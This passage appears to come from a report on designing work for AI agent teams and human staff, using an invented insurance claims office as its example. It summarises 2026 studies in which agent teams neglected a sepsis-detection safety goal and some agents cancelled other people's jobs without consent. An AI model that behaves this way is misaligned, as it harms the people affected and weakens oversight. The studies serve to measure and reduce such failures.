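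Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems*, look to computer science instead. Like a network of computers, a team of agents works on several things at once, each agent sees only part of the situation, and any of them can fail. One result they borrow is Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a job can go when several processors share it. If a proportion *p* of the work can proceed in parallel and there are *s* processors, the job can go at most

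1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With 90 percent of the work in parallel, five agents can be at most 3.6 times as fast as one, and no number of agents can be more than ten times as fast. In coding experiments with up to five agents, teams gained most on tasks with independent parts and almost nothing on tasks whose steps depended on each other.

This supports the Lowlands school's advice to divide work into parallel flows from start to finish. Ten agents that each decide whole claims could process claims nearly ten times as fast as one agent, but four agents that each do one step of a claim, in order, won't settle any single claim sooner than one agent would. Wide roles are also easier to fill with agents than with people, because people need training in each skill, whereas copies of one model have the same skills from the start.

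### Problems that belong to nobody

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether a team of agents behaves as safely as a single agent using the same model. They ran five of Anthropic's models on tasks in which a safety goal conflicted with a business goal.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 percent while discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

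A second program had to recommend 50 news articles that would attract at least five million views, with no more than 5 percent misinformation, but the most popular articles were mostly false. In ten other tasks, agents wrote consulting proposals for clients whose requests ranged from cutting hospital costs to getting round sanctions.

For the two programs, a manager agent split the job into eight parts and gave each to a coder agent. The coders couldn't message one another. The consulting teams had either eleven agents in a flat structure or twelve in a hierarchy.

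On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught fell most for the most capable model, Mythos Preview, whose team scored 59 percentage points below a single agent. Two other strong models dropped by about 35 points each, and the two weakest by 1 and 5. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest drop, at 3 points, while the others dropped by 12 to 17. An office therefore can't predict how a team will behave from a test of one agent, or assume that a better model will make a safer team.

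Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, psychologists' term since the 1960s for people's tendency to do less in an emergency when others could also help. To check for it in the sepsis runs, they had another model read every agent's transcript and record whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, seen it miss patients and tried to fix it. The model had to support each finding with a quotation. It also recorded when an agent left the problem to another agent or argued that nobody needed to fix it.

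With Mythos Preview, teams tested less often than single agents, found harm less often and were less likely to fix what they found. Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for these three behaviours shrank the gap to 4 points, so they accounted for 84 percent of it. They accounted for only 16 percent of the gap on the news task, and even that could be due to chance. The researchers observed the behaviours rather than controlling them, so the sepsis result is strong evidence, but not proof, that the behaviours caused the gap.

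The coders' behaviour was not obviously wrong, since developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coder that rewrites everyone else's files can also do damage. But when every agent keeps to its own part, none is responsible for the safety of the whole program.

The next table shows how much several changes improved the safety score, averaged over the five models.

| Change from the ordinary team | Sepsis, points gained | News, points gained |
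|---|---|---|
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Group chat for all agents | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| One coder named as safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document written by the manager | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and safety document | 31.8 | 8.5 |

The safety lead could change any file, whoever had written it. This worked well on the sepsis task but made almost no difference by itself on the news task. Adding the safety document, which set out what the whole system had to achieve, gave the most reliable results on both. The document seems to work differently from the lead. It did not make agents test more often, and Srinivasan and colleagues infer that it made them more cautious within their own parts. On the consulting tasks, an ethics lead outside the chain of command raised the proposals of one model, Opus 4.1, above those of a single agent.

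Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the researchers told reviewers to look for safety problems. Whether group chat helped depended on the model. On the sepsis task, it recovered 54 of the 59 lost points for Mythos Preview but none for Opus 4.6. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system didn't reliably close the gap either. The reasoning behind that instruction resembles the reason for naming one person instead of a department in an accountability table.

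The safety score rewards caution regardless of cost. A program that treated everyone would catch every case of sepsis, but it would spend $4,000 on each patient. The remedies brought the team's choices closer to those of a single agent, which Srinivasan and colleagues used as their standard, but the experiment can't show that a single agent strikes the right balance between caution and cost.

In the invented claims office, a lead agent that costs £2 an hour and reads 100 claims an hour could check all 1,000 claims a second time for £20 a day. It would pay for itself by preventing one ordinary £200 error every ten days. A lead that uses the same model as the other agents will probably misread the policy in the same ways, so its main use is to catch information that wasn't passed between them, such as a fact from a telephone call that never reached the agent valuing the damage.

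### One agent for everyone or one for each person

Srinivasan's agents all worked for the same client. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that serve different people who need the same limited resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and compared one agent serving everyone with a team in which each person had their own agent.

The table gives results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, with team agents able to message each other.

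| Setting | Measure of success | One agent for everyone | One agent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers share an overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% and 32% | 30% and 12% |
| Programmers share machines that test code before a release | Value of fixes released, as a share of the best possible | 92% and 93% | 81% and 78% |
| Urgent patients need places at a fully booked clinic | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% and 74.2% | 70.5% and 65.3% |
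| Friends share a food order or a booking | One person's particular request honoured | About twice the team's rate | About half the single agent's rate |

Without messages, the teams sharing a computing budget fell to 7 and 2 percent of the best possible result. But at the clinic, Opus 5 did better without messages, scoring 81.0 percent compared with 69.5 percent in matched runs with them. Its agents could still read and write notes on the shared patient records, which may be a better way to pass on facts than messages.

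When patients' details arrived over several calls, the Opus 5 team failed some of those patients. In 57 percent of these failures, the agent handling the patient already had every relevant fact when it last acted, but it tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. In the shared orders, somebody had sent the request to the agent placing the order in at least 94 percent of cases, but the agent often placed the order before the message reached its working context. Cherns wanted information to go first to those who act, and with agents the designer also has to make sure it arrives before they act.

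The Lowlands limit on team size was meant for people, but large teams of AI agents also had problems. When researchers had agents share a budget, only 10 percent of Sonnet 5 agents in teams of sixteen did anything at all, compared with 66 percent in teams of four. The larger teams faced different scenarios, so size may not explain the whole difference.

GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than other runs of the same scenario, because sacrificing one person's work raised the total. The researcher who lost that work would be unlikely to consider this good coordination.

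These results favour using one agent where a single organisation controls the work, as the claims office does. They are less useful where people's interests differ. A claimant may reasonably refuse to let the insurer's agent represent her, even if one agent would settle the claim faster for both.

### How much to specify

The code-release setting is a good test of minimal critical specification because Paliskara and colleagues added instructions a few at a time. The table shows the hardest scenario, in which four fixes had to share one test machine with time for only three.

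| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One agent for everyone | 79% | 79% |
| Team | 65% | 55% |
| Team with a lead but no guidance | 38% | 44% |
| Team with a written charter and no lead | 81% | 58% |
| Team that knows the order of priority | 97% | 67% |
| The same, with a rule to drop the last fix | 83% | 95% |
| Lead and team that know the order | 45% | 67% |
| The same, with a rule that the lead drops the last fix | 95% | 96% |

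The team did worse than a single agent when left to organise itself, and worse still when a lead was appointed without guidance. Knowing which fix mattered most helped, as did a clear rule, for some teams, about what to give up. Most arrangements that included the order of priority had only five runs, so small differences between them are weak evidence.

The other settings needed different instructions. At the clinic, the strongest set instructed agents not to put off urgent patients, to use what they learned from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose to 95.3 percent for Opus 5 and 91.8 percent for Sonnet 5, both above the single agent. For the shared computing budget, every version of a lead improved the team's result, by between 13 and 57 percentage points. The single agents did not get the same extra guidance, so these comparisons show how much the guidance helped,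 but not that a well-instructed team beats a well-instructed single agent.

Agent teams therefore needed more specification than a crew of miners, but this doesn't refute the principle. The miners already agreed about what mattered and when to stop. Agents serving different people had no such agreement, so an order of priority was essential and somebody had to write it down. The principle fails only in its popular form, that managers should set objectives and never the method. The agents seem to have needed a rule to book before ending a call, which is a rule about method.

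Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, found a case where less specification worked better. Agents took turns in a fixed order, saw the finished work of those before them, and chose their own roles or sat out. Another model rated the results 14 percent higher than when a coordinator assigned the roles, and 44 percent higher than when all the agents chose at the same time without seeing each other's work. The designer had to specify the order of work but could leave the roles open. But a weaker model, GLM-5, did about 10 percent worse when agents chose their roles than when Dochkina fixed them.

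The results for the rule about dropping the last fix support the same conclusion. The rule raised Sonnet 5 from 67 to 95 percent but lowered Opus 5 from 97 to 83, and the same pattern appeared in the two easier scenarios. Which instructions are essential seems to depend on the model, so an office that replaces its model should retest its instructions.

An organisation can't yet leave the design of its agent teams entirely to the agents. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) tested teams of agents that act through bodies and found that hierarchies designed by human experts still worked better than those designed by language models.

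### Boundaries and roles

The coders on the sepsis program kept to their own parts, much as the fourteen groups on the Durham coal face had, although no coder earned anything by doing so. Separate pay may have made this pattern worse in Durham, but a badly placed boundary can evidently produce it without separate pay.

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found another drawback of narrow roles. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report that agents working on a small part of a problem lost sight of the ethical limits on the whole problem. When an agent on a consulting team refused to take part, the others stopped emailing it and carried on. Refusal has force among people partly because a person is hard to replace. A team of agents may lose nothing when one refuses, so a designer who relies on refusal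 as a safeguard must also give the refusing agent the power to stop the work.

People take on roles because they have different skills and can't learn everything. Copies of one model have the same skills, but roles can still help by keeping them from all making the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions had to choose between two services, A and B, without seeing each other's choices. They had just learned that A was working again. In all 24 runs with one model, every agent chose A, which could complete only six of the nine jobs, and B went unused. Choosing A was reasonable for each agent individually, but the group needed some agents to choose B.

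Sending two of the agents to B would solve this without making either of them better at B. So a role can be useful just because it makes agents differ from one another. The safety lead's role was useful because it crossed the boundaries between the other roles. Neither reason supports giving an agent a job title and a narrow task just because a human department would have that position.

### Members or equipment

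An AI agent doesn't fit neatly on either side of Emery's division between people and equipment. In *A sociotechnical system perspective on AI*, Kudina and van de Poel (2024) start from three components: technologies, human agents and institutions (the social rules that govern how people deal with each other). They argue that AI adds artificial agents, which adapt to their surroundings by themselves but have no intentions, and technical rules, which govern how these agents interact, much as institutions do for people.

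If they are right, a designer can treat agents as team members for coordination and as equipment for welfare and accountability. An agent needs a task, information and authority that fit together, as a human member does. But it has no career to protect, and Kudina and van de Poel hold that people remain the moral agents. Mortimore's term "non-human knowledge workers" reflects only the similarity to team members. A manager can organise work by naming an agent as safety lead, but a person still has to answer for the result.

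The distinction between institutions and technical rules is also useful in practice. Paliskara and colleagues gave agents that shared an order a set of written house rules against overriding one another and checking out early. Results improved, but the overrides continued. They also tried a technical rule, in which the software blocked an order until the agent had read its messages. When they reran Opus 5's failed orders with this rule, 73 percent honoured the request, compared with 46 percent when nothing was changed. Allowing only a lead to place the order did no better than an unchanged rerun.

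A manager can ask clerks to read their messages but cannot make sure they do. With agents, the office can often turn such a request into a condition that the software enforces, and it should do so for rules that must never fail, such as the cap on payments. But language models can also follow procedures written for people, as the clinic's agents did. For a rule with many exceptions, such as when to move a routine appointment for an urgent patient, a written procedure that leaves room for judgement may work better than a fixed condition.

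## Revising the design as machines improve

Cherns illustrated the principle of incompletion with the Forth Bridge, a railway bridge in Scotland. Until 2002, as Quality Digest explains, painters started at one end, and by the time they reached the other, the first end needed painting again. Cherns thought designing work was similar: "As soon as design is implemented, its consequences indicate the need for redesign."

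The principle matters more with AI because the machine changes too. Steel rusts at a fairly steady rate, so the painters could plan their work. But the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents completed by themselves doubled between March and October 2026, and few organisations redesign jobs that often.

Suppose the supplier of the machine in the invented claims office releases a version that decides 97 percent of claims correctly instead of 95. Clerks have been deciding the 50 claims a day that the machine is least certain about. They get 35 right, where the old version would have got 25 and the new one would get 36. The clerks are as good as before, but having them decide these claims now loses one correct decision a day instead of adding ten, and still costs £375 in staff time.

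Using a machine can also change it. Grote and colleagues point out that developers train AI partly on data from its use, so developers and users depend on each other to keep bias out of it. If the claims office sends its clerks' overrides to the supplier as training examples, a month of careless overrides could make the next version worse. Outsiders may also find it hard to judge a repair. When Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly just blocked the category. It remained unclear whether its developers couldn't find a better solution or lacked the resources to look for one.

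By the early 1980s, the researcher Pava was arguing that organisations should treat change as continuing design rather than as an event, according to STS Roundtable's *Sociotechnical Systems Design for the Digital Coal Mines*. But people can't relearn their jobs every month, so the office has to decide which changes in the machine justify changing the work, and where in the design to start again.

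### The revised Lowlands sequence

Designers in the Lowlands school used to start with strategy, then design the production structure, the control structure and finally the technical systems. Their slogan was "first organise, then automate". Govers and van Amelsvoort keep four steps in almost the same order, but they want designers to consider what digital technology can and can't do during the first three.

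| Step | What designers settle | Where technology now comes in |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Strategy | What the organisation offers, and to whom | It may allow services that used to be impossible |
| 2. Core work | Groups of customers with similar needs, a process for each, then units, teams and jobs | It may replace some tasks and create others |
| 3. Regulation | What each team can control for itself, then what needs a larger unit or the whole organisation | It may take over some regulation or give people better information for it |
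| 4. Digital systems | How to build the systems, in short rounds with their users | Designers build what the first three steps require |

Construction therefore still comes last. Govers and van Amelsvoort think the old approach of considering technology only after designing the jobs is no longer tenable, because people now work "in and through" digital technology rather than just with it. Managers could design the jobs before considering a filing system, because it seldom changed which jobs were needed. A machine that settles some claims and assigns the rest to clerks does change that, so a team that ignored it until step 4 might spend months designing jobs around tasks that no longer needed people.

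For the strategy step, they suggest listing three to five principles the business rests on and reversing each as absurdly as possible. A hospital, for example, assumes that patients come to it for diagnosis. The reverse is that diagnosis goes to the patient, which wearable sensors make possible. The invented insurer assumes that it acts only after customers report damage. If it instead fitted leak sensors under customers' sinks, it might have far fewer burst-pipe claims to divide between clerks and machines.

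Govers and van Amelsvoort call their work a theoretical essay and ask others to test it. They don't compare organisations that used the new sequence with those that used the old one, so the essay can't show whether considering technology earlier leads to better jobs or mainly gives technical experts more influence over strategy. They also predict, without supporting data, a painful end for organisations that keep their old design routines.

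The sequence still helps the office decide how much of the design to reopen. If the claims machine becomes more accurate, the office should return to step 2, because the division of tasks may now be wrong. If the machine learns to schedule staff, the office should return to step 3, and if leak sensors become cheap, it should return to step 1. An office that treats every improvement as a software installation starts at step 4 each time and never considers whether the jobs still make sense.

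### Letting staff correct the system

Designers need to know what is going wrong before they can revise a work system, and much of that information comes from people who work with the machine every day. Herrmann argues that workers' ability to question and adapt an AI system depends on organisational practices as well as on the software. An operator needs time to examine a result and the skill to judge it. She also needs to know that her colleagues and supervisor will appreciate her challenging it.

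One of his examples is the chassis division of a German car maker, which had about 1,500 staff and was introducing software that used sensor readings to warn of equipment failures. Early tests produced many false alarms, and a plant operator had to inspect the equipment each time. Operators began pooling the warnings and deciding which were urgent. If a warning proved false, or a machine broke down without warning, staff had to consider changing the alarm thresholds.

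Managers considered letting only a few "key users" make such changes, because they feared that operators would adjust the software to spare themselves maintenance work. Operators objected that key users would be too far from the equipment to understand it. Herrmann describes an alternative in which operators can try a change immediately on a provisional basis. A team of experienced operators, foremen and workshop specialists then checks the change against past cases and decides whether to keep it.

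This separates the power to try a correction from the power to make it permanent, which addresses part of the managers' worry. Herrmann acknowledges the risk that informal decisions can become hard for anyone outside the team to follow, so he wants staff to document their corrections and tell the people affected. If an operator dismisses an alarm, for instance, the service team must be able to find out why. When staff keep making the same correction, the organisation should reconfigure the system.

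The evidence comes from four interviews and company documents, gathered while the division was still setting up the system. It shows which options the staff saw, but not which one led to fewer breakdowns. The case also depends on a machine that was often wrong. If false alarms became rare, operators would have less to correct, but they would still need a way to report that a new production line had made the old thresholds useless.

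### Participation when the machine knows the work better

The operators argued mainly that they knew the equipment. Mumford also drew on workers' knowledge in the 1980s, when she helped future users of computer systems redesign their own departments before the systems arrived. Systems analysts advised them on technical matters. One of the largest of these projects produced XSEL, an early expert system that helped salespeople at the Digital Equipment Corporation configure computers.

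Participation also had a political purpose, which Mumford calls democracy at work. In the 1970s, a Norwegian law gave workers the right to demand jobs with variety, learning and some decisions of their own. German employers needed their works council's agreement to reorganise. Workers had these rights because they would have to live with the result, whether or not they were the best designers.

If a machine knows the work better than the people who do it, their knowledge is a reason to involve them in design only where they know facts the machine lacks. Their interests are still a reason to involve them. In Danish projects, different groups of employees wanted different solutions, and a better model of the work can't settle that kind of disagreement. If some clerks want their evenings free and others want the extra pay for working evenings, they have to bargain.

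The reason for including people in the design also affects how much power they need. A manager who wants clerks' knowledge can interview them and then decide alone. If the clerks are included because the decision affects them, they need some ability to refuse it. Claimants are affected too, so they also have a case for being heard.

However, an employer may have no reason to grant such power. Mumford found that participation projects usually began with senior managers who wanted stability and were short of labour, and that enthusiasm faded when many people were looking for work. Machines that reduce the need for staff would have the same effect. Such power is therefore more likely to last if it is a right in law or in a collective agreement than if it depends on a manager's invitation.

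### A hiring tool in use

In *Hiring Algorithms*, Van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2019) studied an AI tool at a multinational they call MultiCo. More than 10,000 people a year applied for 100 places on its European trainee programmes. Over seven months, the researchers spent 726 hours observing the recruiters, data scientists and managers who worked with the tool.

MultiCo chose 40 top performers by their appraisal scores and tested them. Applicants then played online games that measured traits such as assertiveness, and an algorithm calculated how closely each applicant matched the top performers, as a percentage. The human resources (HR) team wanted to reduce bias, and the pilot seemed to confirm the need, because assessors tended to prefer extraverts although the top performers were less extraverted than the average employee.

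The HR team chose the tool, then explained its benefits to managers and applicants. Disagreements appeared once people began to use it:

- Recruiters had agreed on a fixed score below which they would reject everyone. They soon made exceptions, because a popular German programme could be choosy and a British one with few applicants couldn't.
- A sales manager was furious that he couldn't hire his own intern, who had done well in the job but scored 30 percent.
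- Some applicants felt that a game gave them no chance to show what they could do. Others cheated, including one who opened a second account after a low score.
- Managers worried about hiring "clones", so some began to look for qualities that the tool didn't measure.

Before the AI hiring tool arrived, everyone at MultiCo supported fairness, and most took it to mean removing personal bias. Using the tool forced them to choose between treating all applicants alike, predicting performance accurately and leaving room to correct mistakes. Van den Broek and colleagues conclude that AI did not just make hiring more or less fair but shaped what people there understood as fair.

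The two reasons for participation apply to different complaints here. The sales manager had knowledge that the tool lacked, though a better tool could have used the intern's record. The dispute over the rejection score was about interests, and even a perfect prediction of each applicant's performance would not determine whether applicants to an unpopular programme should face a lower standard. MultiCo could have asked recruiters, managers and applicants about that before launch, but some of them may not have known what they thought until they saw a real case, which is a good reason to involve them again after launch.

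MultiCo also lost much of its chance to find out whether the tool worked. Recruiters started using the algorithm at different times, one used the wrong version for an extra week, and one group of applicants skipped the filter. As a result, the data scientists could no longer rigorously compare hiring before and after the change. When assessors rejected applicants with 92 percent matches, the HR manager suspected the algorithm and the analytics manager suspected the assessors. Neither could prove it because they had no agreed way to measure who was right.

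If MultiCo had randomly chosen which applicants skipped the filter and recorded who they were, it could have hired some despite their low scores and seen how they performed. Without such a group, a company never learns whether the people its algorithm rejects would have done well.

### What to record at launch

The claims office can avoid MultiCo's problem by recording its starting point. It should keep the results of its test of clerks alone, the machine alone and both together, broken down by type of claim. It should also record the machine's version and instructions, the date each clerk began using it, and the kinds of error that the clerks and the machine make. With a set of old claims that the supplier has never seen, the office can test every later version on the same cases.

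The office should also record why it assigned each task to a clerk or the machine. If the reason is "Clerks decide claims that depend on a telephone call because the facts aren't in the file," somebody can check in six months whether the machine now takes the calls itself. If it does, the reason no longer applies. "Clerks explain refusals because claimants want to talk to a person" needs a different check, because a more accurate machine wouldn't affect that reason.

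Outsiders should be able to examine detailed results, because overall results can hide serious problems. In its own analysis, Pymetrics, another company whose software screens applicants with games, had found no disparities large enough to attract legal scrutiny. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*, reports that independent researchers found more than a quarter of applications from Black job seekers went to positions where the algorithm's results were unequal enough to raise concerns under federal discrimination rules.

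The same researchers found that applicants were rejected from every position they applied for more often than if each decision had been made independently, according to Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection*. No single employer could see that pattern in its own records. An insurer that shares a supplier with its competitors should therefore support industry-wide checks.

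### Which changes should trigger a review

The office can check a few signs routinely and reopen the division of tasks only when one of them changes.

| Change | How the office would notice | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| A new model, or new instructions for the old one | Notice from the supplier, required by contract | The whole division, before the new version decides real claims |
| Different kinds of error, even if there are fewer | Errors in the daily sample, sorted by type | What the machine may decide alone |
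| Falling override quality | A later check of overridden decisions | Which decisions clerks should review |
| The same correction again and again | The record of overrides | The rule, data or form that causes it |
| A court ruling or new policy wording | Managers and clerks | Claims of the affected type |
| Weaker results from clerks working unaided | Their practice claims | Who can take over, since skills fade |

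The second row is easy to miss. Suppose the old version made 50 errors a day, 20 wrong refusals and 30 wrong payments, while the new version makes 30, of which 27 are wrong refusals and 3 are wrong payments. Accuracy has risen from 95 to 97 percent, and the insurer saves money. But seven more families a day are wrongly refused, so the office should reconsider letting the machine refuse claims by itself.

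Override quality is the share of overrides that turn out to be right, and overriding helps only if that share is above half. Clerks who are right in 8 of 20 overrides may have been unlucky, but chance is a very unlikely explanation if they are right in 80 of 200. In that case, the office should change which cases they review or what information they have.

Counting overrides doesn't reveal over-reliance, which Norton (2026) describes among recruiters in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*. Training may help a little. HR Dive reports that in a University of Washington study, bias fell by 13 percent among participants who began with a test of their own bias. Most of the problem would remain, so the office also needs to check the decisions in its random sample where people agreed with the machine.

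### Who decides, and how to go back

Anyone who works with the machine should be able to restrict it quickly, while giving it more freedom should take longer. If a clerk pauses a type of refusal, the claims manager decides whether to keep the restriction, much as Herrmann's team decides whether to keep an operator's provisional change. Before letting the machine decide more, the manager should need test results and, if the change would alter the clerks' jobs, the agreement of their representatives. Claimants should also have a representative, perhaps a consumer group with access to the complaints. The machine can propose a new division of work, and its proposal may well be the best, but it should not approve an extension of its own powers.

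The safest way to introduce a new version is to run it alongside the old one for a while, with only the old version's decisions taking effect. Suppose the two disagree on 60 of a day's 1,000 claims. To compare them, clerks need to examine only those 60, because the versions are either both right or both wrong on the rest. This takes 15 hours and costs £450. If the new version is right on 40 of the 60 and the old one on 20, the new version makes 20 more correct decisions a day. The office would still have to sample the other 940 claims for errors that both versions make.

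The new version could then decide a randomly chosen tenth of claims for a month, with the old arrangement returning on a set date unless the manager renews the change. The date matters because people seldom reverse a trial that nobody has complained about. During the trial, the office should keep the old version, its settings and the authority to switch back without the supplier's help.

Staff cuts are harder to reverse than software changes. If the office dismisses its clerks on the first day of the trial, it may need months to hire and train replacements, even though it can restore the old version of the software within minutes. It should keep the clerks until the trial is over and include their wages for that period in the cost of the new machine. The supplier may also withdraw the old version, so the contract should specify how long it will remain available.
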